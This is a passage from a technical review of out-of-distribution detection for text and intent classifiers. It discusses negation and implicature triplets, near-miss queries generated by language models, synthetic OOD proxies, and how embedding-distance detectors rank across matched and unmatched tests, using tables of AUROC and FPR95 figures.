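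In Arora and colleagues' simulation, described earlier, positive examples cluster around 1 and negative examples around −1 in every semantic dimension. An edit that subtracts 2 in each of these dimensions moves a positive example to the matching position in the negative cluster. Its density and the classifier's confidence are then typical of a negative example, so neither score marks it as unfamiliar. An incomplete edit leaves the example between the clusters, where the classifier is less confident.

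Edits can easily be incomplete, because workers asked for minimal changes may alter only a few of the features that matter. When two workers edited the same review in Kaushik and colleagues' data, on average both changed only about a quarter of the places that either changed. Some of the edited reviews that MSP flags may therefore be mixed, with a new verdict in one sentence and traces of the old one in another.

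Other edits take a text outside the label set. Suppose the bank's assistant handles lost cards and damaged cards, but not found ones. Changing "I lost my card" to "I damaged my card" changes the request to another supported intent, so the assistant should answer it. Changing it to "I found my card" produces a request that matches no supported intent, so the assistant should abstain. Whether a text is OOD depends on the label set rather than the number of changed words, since both edits replace only one. If the bank dropped its intent for damaged cards, the "damaged" version would become OOD too.

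### Negated requests and indirect requests

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024) test negation and implicature together in *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*. Each item is a triplet made up of an ordinary request, a negation of it, and an implicature, which is a request that hints at the same intent. For example, "I don't want to order pizza" uses the vocabulary of a food order without placing one, while a customer who writes "I am really hungry" may be placing an order without using that vocabulary.

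They started from the test queries of BANKING77, CLINC150 and HWU64, a third intent dataset, and used OpenAI's models to write the rest. Their first attempts at negation didn't always change the intent. For example, GPT-4 negated "are there restrictions for carry-ons on Delta" as "are there no restrictions for carry-ons on delta", which is still a question about the rules for carry-ons.

The team therefore wrote several negated versions of each intent by hand. For each query, they picked one at random and had GPT-4 edit the query to match it, giving the model six handwritten examples. One edited query is "please don't change my name, it was a mistake".

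For the implicatures, GPT-3.5 generated ten situations for each intent, and GPT-4 wrote three queries for each situation. GPT-4 was not given the original queries, so an implicature has the same intent as an original query but may differ in its details. Examples include "i think my bags missed the connection" for the lost luggage intent and "i can't decide what to have for dinner" for the coin flip intent.

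Eight people from the team's organisation then checked a sample of 60 queries of each type, with three people judging each query. The team dropped queries that did not receive three judgements, which left 59 of each type. By majority vote, all 59 originals conveyed the intent, as did 52 of the implicatures and nine of the negations. Implicatures should convey the intent and negations should not, so about 12% of the implicatures and 15% of the negations were faulty. If the faults are independent, about a quarter of the triplets contain at least one.

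The test then compares cosine distances between embeddings. In the strict version, an encoder succeeds if the original is closer to the implicature than to the negation. In the relaxed version, it succeeds if the implicature is closer to the original than to the negation. Zhang, Singh and colleagues also ran both versions with another ordinary query of the same intent in place of the implicature. The table gives the share of triplets on which each encoder succeeded. Random distances would give 50%.

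| Encoder | Implicature, strict | Implicature, relaxed | Ordinary query, strict | Ordinary query, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT (general-purpose) | 3.9 | 68.9 | 22.6 | 84.8 |
| IAE (trained for intents) | 3.2 | 67.3 | 24.0 | 84.3 |
| Instructor, base | 2.0 | 68.0 | 19.1 | 86.1 |
| Instructor, large | 3.6 | 71.0 | 23.4 | 87.5 |

On the strict version, the negation was closer than the implicature at least 96% of the time. There are too few faulty triplets to explain this. Indirect requests can't fully explain it either, because the negation was usually closer even when the alternative was a plain request for the same thing.

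The relaxed version is easier because the implicature shares few words with either the original or the negation. For example, an encoder might give cosine distances of 0.05 between the original and its negation, 0.30 between the original and the implicature, and 0.32 between the negation and the implicature. It would fail the strict version because 0.30 is far more than 0.05, but pass the relaxed version because 0.30 is slightly less than 0.32.

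### What the triplets imply for distance scores

If a detector's only reference text were the original request, any distance threshold high enough to accept the implicature in this example (0.30) would also accept the negation (0.05). For at least 96% of the triplets, the detector would wrongly rank the implicature as less familiar than the negation, much as perplexity misranked the antonym pairs.

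The implication is less certain for a real detector, which has many reference texts. The original requests came from test sets, so they wouldn't be among the training queries, and an implicature might be close to some other query with the same intent. The word overlap still suggests that a detector could make this mistake, because the negations shared considerably more wording with the training queries than the implicatures did. But Zhang, Singh and colleagues didn't run any OOD detectors, so they didn't measure how often a nearest-neighbour score would make it.

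The embeddings do contain information about negation, but shared vocabulary has a larger effect on the overall distance. Another test checked whether an encoder placed each query closer to the name of its intent or to the name of a negated version. Three of the encoders placed 78% to 82% of the negations correctly. The large Instructor model's score is 87% in one table of the paper and about 79% in others.

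Mahalanobis distance might use this information better than cosine distance does. If training queries rarely contain negation, their embeddings may hardly vary in the direction that encodes it, and Mahalanobis distance gives such directions more weight. This is speculation, because Zhang, Singh and colleagues tested only cosine distance.

Training can also change the distances. The team fine-tuned the large Instructor model on generated examples, pulling queries with the same intent together and pushing those with different intents apart. On the half of the data kept for testing, success on the strict version with implicatures rose from 3.3% to 20.4%, though the negation was still closer about four times out of five. Accuracy at recognising ordinary intents from ten examples per intent also rose slightly, from 86.2% to 87.2%.

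The balance of the generated examples mattered. On the development data, a version trained without the generated same-intent examples did slightly better than the team's best model on the strict triplets (22.8% against 20.8%), but it was worse than the untrained encoder at recognising ordinary intents (83.0% against 86.1%).

Zhang, Singh and colleagues argue that an intent classifier should reject both negated and out-of-scope requests, but that customers may expect different responses to them. If someone tells the bank's assistant "no, I don't want to block my card", the assistant should leave the card alone and carry on. Replying that it can't help with that kind of request would confuse the customer. A benchmark that counts negations as OOD can test whether a detector stops the wrong action, but not whether the assistant responds well.

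### Supported requests in new words

The implicatures also show that a system can misclassify supported requests when their wording is unfamiliar. With ten examples per intent, the four encoders classified 83% to 86% of the original queries correctly, but only 28% to 34% of the implicatures. An assistant that relied on these embeddings would often misread indirect requests, so flagging them could prevent mistakes even though their intents are supported. The same conflict between flagging unfamiliar meaning and flagging likely errors arose with the film reviews.

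Part of this drop comes from ambiguity in the implicatures. "Set the mood please", for example, could be a request to change the lights or to play music. To see how much ambiguity mattered, Zhang, Singh and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the intent of each implicature from the large Instructor model's top five predictions and the correct intent. GPT-4 chose the correct one 55.2% of the time, much more often than the encoder, although the short list made its task easier. For many of the queries where GPT-4 disagreed with the label, the sensible response is to ask the customer what they mean, so a detector that flags them isn't necessarily wrong.

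A fairer test would use rewordings that leave no doubt about the intent. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Benchmarking the Covariate Shift Robustness of Open-world Intent Classification Approaches*, point out that existing benchmarks test whether a system detects unsupported intents, but not whether it still accepts supported ones when the queries come from a new distribution. They built two datasets of such queries and call the change in distribution covariate shift, which is close to what Arora and colleagues call background shift.

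A high AUROC on such queries is a bad result for an assistant that should answer every supported request, since the detector is likely to reject customers' requests because of how they are written.

MSP scored between 51.6 and 61.7 on the four inference stress tests that change only the wording, so it reacted only a little to the added phrases and misspellings, as it should. Two other tests change the meaning. MSP scored 75.8 on Numerical Reasoning, which fits a detector that is more sensitive to meaning than to wording, but it scored 55.3 on Antonym, lower than on three of the four wording tests. Because there are only two meaning tests and their scores differ by about 20 points, the evidence that MSP reacts selectively to meaning is weak.

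The stress tests also poorly represent how people reword text. People don't add "and true is true" to a sentence five times, for example. The word-count oracle scored at least 98.4 on all four wording tests, so the changes are easy to detect from word counts. Neither Arora and colleagues nor Zhang, Singh and colleagues tested a detector on ordinary paraphrases in a fixed style.

Such a test could take a single set of supported queries and have a writer edit each one in two ways, once to give it a different, unsupported meaning and once to paraphrase it, changing the same number of words each time. The "lost" and "found" card requests would then be joined by a paraphrase such as "I misplaced my card yesterday", which also differs from the original in one word. If a language model wrote all the versions, it would also have to rewrite the in-distribution queries, so that the detector couldn't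 recognize the edited ones by the model's style. Because both edits depart equally far from the original wording, the useful result would be the share of trios in which the detector scores the request with the new meaning as more unfamiliar than the paraphrase.

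## Near-miss queries written by a language model

Crowd workers rarely write unsupported requests that closely resemble supported ones, and editing queries by hand is slow. In *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, Li, Larson and Leach (2024) had a language model write such requests instead. They call these hard-negative out-of-scope queries, which share features with a supported intent but ask for something else. Their example for an assistant that reports bank balances is "How do I balance on the river bank?"

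### From keywords to queries

The method starts with an intent's training queries. For CLINC150's "translate" intent, these include "How do I say hello in french" and "Can you say hello in spanish". Li and colleagues reduced each word to its dictionary form, dropped stop words and words of one or two letters, and kept the five most frequent words that remained, which included "hello" and "say" for this intent.

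They then gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the intent's name and five of its queries. For each pair of keywords, they asked it for questions of fewer than 15 tokens that contained both words and had nothing to do with the intent. The results included "Should I say hello to my neighbors every morning" and "How to say the spanish word for hello".

The second of these is a request for a translation, so it should not be in the set. To remove such mistakes, the researchers had GPT-3.5 check each query against the intent it was supposed to avoid, and then check the queries that passed against a list of all the dataset's intent names. Finally, they read the remaining queries themselves, compared doubtful ones with in-scope examples, and discarded any whose label they couldn't agree on.

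They settled on two keywords after trying other numbers. Queries with one keyword looked less like the in-scope data, and when given three or more, GPT-3.5 often left one out or wrote a supported request. They also tried choosing the words that mattered most to a trained SVM, but this gave fewer than five keywords for 65 of CLINC150's 150 intents.

They applied the method to CLINC150, BANKING77, HWU64 and two older intent datasets, ATIS (air travel) and Snips (a voice assistant). The table shows some queries that passed every check.

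| Dataset | Intent | Required words | Near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | find phone | find, locate | how do i find and locate a lost pet |
| BANKING77 | card arrival | track, sent | can i track my sent documents |
| BANKING77 | age limit | age, children | what are age-appropriate money lessons for children |
| HWU64 | make coffee | make, machine | how do i make a homemade washing machine |
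| Snips | book restaurant | book, reservation | can i book a reservation for the flight |
| Snips | get weather | like, going | what's the vibe like going there |

Some of these queries are much nearer misses than others. The flight reservation differs from a restaurant booking only in what the customer wants to book. But "like" and "going" don't suggest the weather, even though they are common in weather requests. The method picks them because it looks only at how frequent a word is within an intent, even if the word is just as common in other intents.

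Most of the published examples also change the subject, for example from phones to pets. The held-out intents in BANKING77-OOS keep the subject but let the wording vary. Neither approach reliably produces a query like "I found my card yesterday, can you unblock it?", which keeps both the subject and most of the words.

### What the checks removed

Five keywords make ten pairs, and Li and colleagues asked for four queries per pair, or 40 per intent. The totals for CLINC150 and Snips match this rate, but BANKING77's 1,440 queries would cover only 36 of its 77 intents. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

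| Dataset | Generated | Left after check against one intent | Left after check against all intents | Kept after reading | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 6,000 | 4,442 | 2,278 | 2,266 | 38% |
| BANKING77 | 1,440 | 1,169 | 742 | 734 | 51% |
| ATIS | 640 | 458 | 226 | 220 | 34% |
| Snips | 280 | 200 | 95 | 90 | 32% |
| HWU64 | 2,720 | 1,903 | 438 | 422 | 16% |
| All five | 11,080 | 8,172 | 3,779 | 3,732 | 34% |

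GPT-3.5 rejected about a quarter of its own queries in the first check and more than half of the rest in the second. The researchers then found that only 47 of the 3,779 remaining queries (1.2%) were in scope.

That 1.2% measures only one kind of error. Nobody reviewed the 7,301 queries that GPT-3.5 rejected, so the number of good near-misses among them is unknown. Li and colleagues don't consider such losses critical, since their goal was to generate out-of-scope queries. But GPT-3.5 is most likely to wrongly reject an out-of-scope query when it closely resembles a supported request, so the filter may have removed many of the hardest examples.

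The second check removed 77% of the HWU64 queries that had passed the first, the largest share for any dataset. The number of intents can't explain this, because CLINC150 has more than twice as many and lost only 49%. HWU64 has two catch-all intents, one for factual questions and one for miscellaneous remarks. Li and colleagues left both out when training and testing classifiers, but they don't say whether they also removed the two names from the list they gave GPT-3.5. If they didn't, almost any general-knowledge question would have matched a supported intent.

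### How BERT did

Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, only on in-scope queries, and scored the test queries with MSP and energy. For comparison, they also tested "general" out-of-scope queries, taken from CLINC150's 1,000 test queries after removing any that fitted an intent in the other datasets. The table gives BERT's MSP results in percent, first for general queries and then for near-misses. FPR95 here is the share of out-of-scope queries that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of in-scope ones.

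| Dataset | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 96.8 / 91.4 | 12.1 / 32.6 |
| BANKING77 | 96.4 / 81.0 | 20.5 / 63.9 |
| ATIS | 96.4 / 95.3 | 17.9 / 24.5 |
| Snips | 95.6 / 86.4 | 22.3 / 40.0 |
| HWU64 | 92.1 / 91.7 | 39.2 / 46.2 |

The near-misses were clearly harder on three of the five datasets. On BANKING77, BERT's AUROC fell by 15.4 points, and the share of out-of-scope queries it wrongly accepted tripled. A classifier trained only on banking queries may have learned to associate "track" and "sent" with cards, because its training data never used them otherwise. On CLINC150, the drop was only 5.4 points, perhaps because the dataset covers ten domains, so the same words appear in more than one kind of request.

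On HWU64 the AUROC fell by 0.4 points, too small a change to be meaningful with 422 near-misses. The general queries were already hard for this classifier, perhaps because HWU64's intents range from alarms to coffee machines. The severe filtering could also have left mostly easy near-misses. FPR95 rose by 7 points, so the classifier wrongly accepted a larger share of near-misses than of general queries at that threshold.

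As in BANKING77-OOS, the general queries for BANKING77 come from another source, which probably makes them easier to detect and explains part of the drop on BANKING77. In CLINC150, the in-scope and general queries share a source, so its 5.4-point drop is the better estimate of how much shared words hurt MSP.

The researchers also report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which seems to contradict the AUROC. AUPR was higher for near-misses than for general queries on ATIS (98.9 against 97.2), Snips (99.3 against 98.2) and HWU64 (98.8 against 97.1), although AUROC was lower on all three.

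AUPR depends on how many queries of each kind a test contains. In-scope queries are the positive class here, so precision is the share of accepted queries that are in scope. Suppose a detector accepts 900 of 1,000 in-scope queries. If it also wrongly accepts 10% of 1,000 general queries, precision is 900/1,000, or 90%. If it instead wrongly accepts 30% of only 90 near-misses, precision is 900/927, or 97%. The detector's error rate is three times as high on near-misses as on general queries, but precision is higher because the test contains so few near-misses.

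Snips has 90 near-misses and up to 1,000 general queries, so its two AUPR figures aren't comparable. CLINC150 has the opposite imbalance, with more than twice as many near-misses as general queries, so AUPR exaggerates the drop, falling from 98.2 to 91.4. AUROC and FPR95 don't have this problem because neither depends on the relative number of queries.

Li and colleagues report that FPR95 was higher for near-misses with all three classifiers and both scores. They give exact figures only for BERT with MSP, so their paper doesn't show whether energy handles near-misses better. They did not test embedding distances.

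### What training on near-misses teaches a classifier

Near-misses are also useful as training data. Li and colleagues put 80% of the out-of-scope queries into BERT's training set under a new "out-of-scope" label and kept 20% for testing. They scored each test query by the highest probability that BERT gave to any in-scope intent. The table shows the AUROC after training with no out-of-scope queries, with general ones, and with near-misses.

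| Dataset | General queries: none | with general | with near-misses | Near-misses: none | with general | with near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 96.8 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 98.8 |
| BANKING77 | 96.4 | 99.7 | 98.9 | 81.0 | 87.4 | 99.6 |
| ATIS | 96.4 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 95.3 | 97.4 | 99.6 |
| Snips | 95.6 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 86.4 | 91.9 | 99.9 |
| HWU64 | 92.1 | 96.5 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 98.5 |

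On BANKING77, training on near-misses raised the AUROC on held-out near-misses from 81.0 to 99.6, while training on general queries raised it only to 87.4. BERT trained on both kinds scored at least 96.1 on general queries and at least 98.6 on near-misses for every dataset.

One possible explanation is that BERT learned to distinguish meanings more finely. After seeing "Should I say hello to my neighbors every morning" labelled as out of scope, it may have learned that "say" and "hello" indicate a translation request only when the query also mentions a language. Li and colleagues hope for this kind of learning when they conclude that near-misses make classifiers more robust.

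BERT may instead have learned to recognise GPT-3.5's writing. People wrote the in-scope queries and GPT-3.5 wrote all the near-misses, so a classifier that could tell human writing from GPT-3.5's would score almost perfectly without learning anything about intents. Only a test with in-scope queries written by GPT-3.5 could rule this out, and Li and colleagues didn't run one.

People wrote the general queries, so a classifier that had learned only GPT-3.5's style would gain nothing on them. But on BANKING77, training on near-misses raised the AUROC on general queries from 96.4 to 98.9, closing about 70% of the gap to 100. On ATIS, it closed almost 90% of the gap. These gains are some evidence that BERT learned something besides GPT-3.5's style on these two datasets.

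The classifier might still have learned something fairly crude. Most of the published near-misses, like the general queries, are about subjects the assistant doesn't cover, such as pets and bridges. A classifier that learned "this isn't about banking" would improve on both without getting better at telling a lost card from a found one.

On HWU64, by contrast, training on near-misses cut the shortfall on held-out near-misses by 82%, from 8.3 points to 1.5, but cut the shortfall on general queries by only 4%, from 7.9 to 7.6. The training helped BERT almost entirely on queries written by GPT-3.5. This is consistent with BERT having learned GPT-3.5's style, but it could also mean that general queries cross a different part of HWU64's boundary.

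The Snips result is also somewhat suspicious. Training on only about 72 near-misses raised the AUROC on the rest from 86.4 to 99.9. So few examples could teach BERT a simple cue, but they cover very little of what people might ask. The test set had only about 18 near-misses, so the exact figure means little.

The training and test queries may also be too similar. GPT-3.5 wrote up to four queries for each pair of keywords, and the researchers don't mention keeping each pair's queries together in either the training set or the test set. If one query about greeting neighbours was in the training set and another in the test set, BERT could have got the second right because it had trained on the first. Li and colleagues did show GPT-3.5 its earlier outputs to avoid duplicates, which should have limited this problem.

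### Cues in the prompt and the filter

Several choices in the method could help a classifier recognise a near-miss without using its meaning. The prompt asks for a question, and all 13 sample near-misses in the paper are questions. Many supported requests are commands, such as CLINC150's "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way", so a classifier trained on near-misses and supported requests could treat any command as in scope.

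The 15-token limit is a weaker cue. A query longer than that must be in scope, but any other query could be in or out of scope. The limit should matter more for BANKING77 than for CLINC150, whose queries are shorter.

The required keywords make near-misses harder for a detector that has never seen one, because they remove part of the difference in vocabulary. But a classifier trained on near-misses could use the keywords as a cue. GPT-3.5 sometimes has to force both words into a sentence, as in "find and locate a lost pet", where a person would probably use only one of the two verbs. The words GPT-3.5 adds freely, such as "pet" or "washing", may also hardly ever appear in supported requests. A baseline trained on word counts would show how well vocabulary alone separates near-misses from supported requests, but the paper doesn't include one.

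The filter keeps a query only if GPT-3.5 classifies it as unrelated to every intent on the list. This leaves a subtler cue, because it removes queries near the boundary between supported and unsupported requests, and a classifier can place its boundary anywhere in the resulting gap and still score well. The filter also makes the set unsuitable for testing GPT-3.5 as a detector, since the researchers have already removed the queries it would misclassify. Models trained in a similar way may share some of those mistakes, so their scores could also be too high.

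### Training on synthetic text and testing on real text

A detector can't catch out-of-distribution (OOD) text by recognizing a generator's style if the generator didn't write that text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, to generate texts they call proxies for OOD data. They trained detectors on these texts and tested them on existing datasets.

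Their main experiments cover two tasks. For toxicity detection, the in-distribution texts are news-site comments from the Civil Comments dataset. For harm detection, they are prompts and responses from BeaverTails, a dataset for testing the safety of language models. The harmful ones involve non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating. The team fine-tuned Llama-2 13B to sort texts into acceptable, unacceptable and OOD, using the proxies as training examples for the OOD class. For comparison, they trained an "ideal" version on real OOD text from the same source as the test set. They also applied MSP, energy, ReAct and DICE to a classifier trained without real or proxy OOD text.

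Abbas and colleagues say the method removes the need for OOD data, but their prompts describe each test set. For GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, they ask for problems that involve a named person or subject and for solutions that end with the answer after a particular marker, as GSM8K's do. For ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, they ask for implicitly toxic text without slurs and list the groups to write about. The four comparison scores use no such information. The results therefore show how well a detector does when its builders already know what kind of unfamiliar text to expect.

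With that knowledge, the detectors using the proxies had an FPR95 of zero on plainly different text (GSM8K and a set of programming problems), whether the familiar texts were comments or BeaverTails prompts. The table gives the AUROC on the four test sets that the team classes as near-OOD.

| In-distribution | OOD | MSP | Energy | ReAct | DICE | Trained on proxies | Trained on real OOD text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
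| Civil Comments | SST-2 film reviews | 54.3 | 73.3 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 97.7 | 100.0 |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen | 65.8 | 68.7 | 67.6 | 63.4 | 96.6 | 98.7 |
| BeaverTails, unethical behaviour | BeaverTails, sex, drugs and weapons | 72.0 | 65.9 | 27.8 | 38.0 | 84.6 | 94.5 |
| BeaverTails, unethical behaviour | BeaverTails, discrimination and hate speech | 53.6 | 59.0 | 47.5 | 54.4 | 74.4 | 86.4 |

Only the two BeaverTails tests are matched, because both halves of each test come from one corpus and differ in the category of harm. The proxies also fell furthest short of real OOD text on these tests, by 10 and 12 points, compared with about two points on the others. On the test with sex, drugs and weapons, adding the OOD class with proxies lowered accuracy on the original task from 83.5% to 68.9%. Using real OOD text instead also lowered it, to 73.5%, so the proxies aren't the only cause.

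The film reviews are good evidence that a detector can learn more than a generator's style. Critics wrote the SST-2 snippets, some of which are fragments such as "oscar-worthy performance", while Llama 3's proxies are complete, chatty sentences that praise or condemn a film. The detector still separated the critics' snippets from the news comments with an AUROC of 97.7, so it had probably learned to recognise text about films. However, film reviews and news comments differ in subject, which is easier to learn than a boundary between two similar requests.

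ToxiGen is less informative because a language model wrote it. The news comments come from people, so a detector trained on Llama 3's proxies could have caught some ToxiGen statements because they read like machine-written text. It is also doubtful whether ToxiGen is OOD in meaning, since its statements are either toxic or harmless, like the comments. The benchmark counts as errors all 86 ToxiGen statements that the detector classified as toxic instead of OOD, although 77 of them were toxic.

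Abbas and colleagues compare the proxies with real OOD text by plotting sentence embeddings in two dimensions. They conclude that the proxies form more general clusters and surround the in-distribution text with a broader boundary. The plot does not measure the difference, and a two-dimensional projection can distort distances. The printed examples suggest that the proxies are less varied than the real text in at least one respect. Two of the three maths proxies are about how long two people would take to finish a job together, while the three real problems are about gnomes, shared money and mowing lawns.

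Abbas and colleagues also tested whether proxies help with text that the prompts didn't describe. They trained a detector on proxies for ToxiGen and GSM8K, and its FPR95 on the programming problems was zero. Proxies for one kind of far-OOD text can thus help with another, but the team reports no such test for the matched BeaverTails categories.

### Generated negatives and embedding distances

Neither Li and colleagues nor Abbas and colleagues tested embedding distances. The closest evidence is from Zhang, Singh and colleagues, who found with triplets that encoders usually placed a request nearer to its negation than to an indirect request for the same thing. Their fine-tuning experiment also bears on whether encoders learn meaning or style from generated negatives, because Falcon-40B, an open model, wrote the training examples and GPT-4 wrote the test queries.

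In the triplets with implicatures, GPT-4 wrote both the negation and the implicature, so an encoder couldn't use GPT-4's style to identify which one should be closer to the original. Fine-tuning still helped on the strict version, but only when the training data included the generated negatives. On the development data, the untrained encoder succeeded on 4.1% of the triplets, the best encoder on 20.8%, and an encoder trained without the generated negatives on only 3.1%. Language-model negatives can therefore teach an encoder something about meaning.

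Developers of search systems use a similar method. *DIVER* (2025) uses a language model to write texts that share a few keywords with a query but have an unrelated meaning. For a query about growing roses, such a text might discuss rose-coloured lipstick. The system's embedding model trains on these texts so that it relies less on matching keywords. The texts are training data for search, not a test of OOD detection.

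Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, measured embedding distances on generated text, though most of their queries are further from the supported task. GPT-4o wrote the system prompts, which tell an assistant what it is for, and both the on-topic and off-topic user prompts. An off-topic prompt might ask a healthcare assistant for a Python program. Because GPT-4o wrote both kinds of user prompt, they can't be told apart by author alone, although a model may still write the two kinds differently.

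On 17,201 held-out pairs, cosine similarity between the system prompt and the user prompt had an AUROC of 89, but it caught only 42% of the off-topic prompts at the threshold Chua and colleagues chose. A nearest-neighbour method scored 90, but it used three off-topic examples as well as three on-topic ones, so it didn't rely on familiar text alone. Two classifiers fine-tuned on the generated pairs scored 99.

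If embedding distances miss many plainly off-topic requests, near-misses that reuse an intent's keywords could be even harder to detect. But Chua and colleagues measured the distance to a description of the task, whereas a detector for a bank's assistant would measure the distance to actual customer queries, which should be a better reference. Li and colleagues have published their near-misses, so researchers could run that comparison without generating new text.

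## How detector rankings change between matched and unmatched tests

Someone choosing a detector for the bank's assistant needs to know whether a ranking from one kind of test holds on another. Most of the studies described so far can't show this, because they used only one kind of test or left out embedding distances. Baran and colleagues ran both kinds and found that the same two detectors ranked highest on newsgroup topics and review corpora. Four other studies, from 2022 and 2023, also ran embedding distances on both matched and unmatched tests.

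Some of their unmatched tests are background pairs like those of Arora and colleagues. Others are cross-task pairs, which change both the labels and the source, for example from newsgroup posts to image captions. In all four studies, FPR95 is the share of OOD texts that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution texts.

### Whether scores fall on matched tests

Uppaal and colleagues compared two versions of RoBERTa's base model. They kept one frozen after pretraining and fine-tuned the other for ten epochs on the in-distribution labels. With each version, they measured Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance (KNN).

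Their matched test splits HuffPost articles by category. Unlike Arora and colleagues, they kept categories with similar meanings, such as Arts and Arts & Culture, on the same side of the split, so the test should contain fewer near-duplicates. The table gives AUROC in percent, mostly from single training runs. Its first column averages seven cross-task pairs, with 20 Newsgroups as the familiar text.

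| Encoder and score | 20 Newsgroups against seven other datasets | IMDB against SST-2 | HuffPost split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, Mahalanobis | 99.9 | 99.6 | 55.0 |
| Frozen, KNN | 99.8 | 96.7 | 81.6 |
| Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | 96.3 | 89.3 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned, KNN | 94.9 | 86.5 | 92.4 |

(The paper's main results print identical HuffPost figures for two training methods, so the fine-tuned figures in the last column come from its epoch-by-epoch results.)

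The frozen encoder did much worse on the HuffPost split than on the film reviews, by 15 points with KNN and 45 with Mahalanobis distance. The fine-tuned encoder did six points better with KNN and less than a point worse with Mahalanobis distance. Matched tests are therefore harder than background pairs for the frozen encoder, but not for the fine-tuned one. All four detectors did worse on the HuffPost split than on the cross-task pairs.

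Even the best of these detectors would be hard to use. Fine-tuned KNN had an AUROC of 92.4 on the HuffPost split, but it accepted almost half of the articles from unseen categories at the 95% threshold.

The geometry of the embeddings suggests why the frozen encoder performed poorly. The encoder places a whole corpus in one tight cluster, so text from another corpus falls outside it and is easy to detect, but the categories within a single corpus overlap. Uppaal and colleagues found that the centres of the HuffPost classes were on average only about 3 degrees apart in the frozen embeddings and almost 90 degrees apart after one epoch of fine-tuning. Their measure of the gap between familiar and held-out articles grew from 0.14 to 12.2 degrees.

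This may also explain why frozen Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance on the HuffPost split, while frozen KNN reached 81.6. If the class centres almost coincide, the distance to the nearest one is almost the same as the distance to the middle of the corpus. KNN compares an article with individual training articles, and the closest ones may still share its subject.

### Whether the order changes

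The four detectors rank in exactly opposite orders on the film reviews and the HuffPost split. Most of this reversal comes from the choice of encoder rather than the score. Uppaal and colleagues also tested MSP and energy on three pairs: 20 Newsgroups against the inference dataset RTE, IMDB against SST-2, and the HuffPost split. With the encoder fine-tuned for ten epochs, both distances beat energy and energy beat MSP on all three pairs. Only the two distances changed order, with Mahalanobis ahead on the unmatched pairs and KNN ahead on the matched one.

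Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*. They tested 12 detectors on four background pairs and four semantic pairs, using RoBERTa-base for every detector except perplexity, which they computed with GPT-2. Two of the background pairs use SST-2 and IMDB, and the other two use tweets and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Each dataset is the familiar text in one pair and the unfamiliar text in another.

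The semantic pairs are Arora and colleagues' HuffPost split, a split of AG News, CLINC150 with its out-of-scope queries, and ROSTD, a set of dialogue requests with 12 known intents. The table shows the mean AUROC over each group of pairs. The last column leaves out ROSTD, for reasons explained below.

| Detector | Background pairs | Semantic pairs | Semantic pairs without ROSTD |
|---|---|---|---|
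| Mahalanobis, frozen | 93.3 | 74.2 | 67.2 |
| KNN, frozen | 92.7 | 78.7 | 72.7 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned with margin loss | 85.5 | 87.5 | 84.2 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned with contrastive loss | 76.7 | 87.7 | 83.9 |
| Perplexity | 74.3 | 61.0 | 53.0 |
| KNN, fine-tuned | 72.6 | 89.5 | 86.1 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 72.2 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Local outlier factor, fine-tuned | 67.1 | 85.8 | 81.9 |
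| MSP | 65.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Energy | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.3 |

The two detectors missing from the table are variants of MSP that scored about the same as energy. The margin and contrastive losses both add contrastive learning to ordinary fine-tuning.

As Arora and colleagues had found, perplexity beat MSP on background pairs and lost to it on semantic pairs. But embedding distances did best in both settings, with frozen ones leading on background pairs and fine-tuned ones on semantic pairs. Average scores for the frozen distances and perplexity were lower on semantic pairs than on background pairs, while those for all the other detectors were higher.

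ROSTD is classed as a semantic pair, but its results follow the pattern of a background pair. Frozen Mahalanobis distance scored 95.2 on it and perplexity 85.1, both well above MSP's 75.4. On the other three semantic pairs, perplexity was close to chance. The known and unknown requests in ROSTD therefore probably differ in wording or source as well as in intent.

### A rank correlation worked through

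Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on how far two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For n detectors without ties, where d is the difference between a detector's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The next table ranks the seven distance-based detectors of Chen and colleagues by FPR95, separately for one background pair (SST-2 as the familiar text and IMDB as the OOD text) and for the HuffPost split. Rank 1 is the lowest error.

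| Detector | FPR95, SST-2 against IMDB | Rank | FPR95, HuffPost split | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN, frozen | 0.00 | 1 | 84.56 | 6 | 25 |
| Mahalanobis, frozen | 0.01 | 2 | 90.14 | 7 | 25 |
| Mahalanobis, margin loss | 32.61 | 3 | 59.31 | 3 | 0 |
| KNN, fine-tuned | 87.87 | 4 | 56.51 | 1 | 9 |
| Mahalanobis, contrastive loss | 88.05 | 5 | 67.00 | 4 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 91.28 | 6 | 58.16 | 2 | 16 |
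| Local outlier factor, fine-tuned | 93.39 | 7 | 70.83 | 5 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 80, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 80) / (7 × 48) = 1 − 480/336 ≈ −0.43

A detector that does well on one of these tests therefore tends to do badly on the other. But with only seven detectors, a correlation this far from zero would turn up about a third of the time even if the rankings were unrelated.

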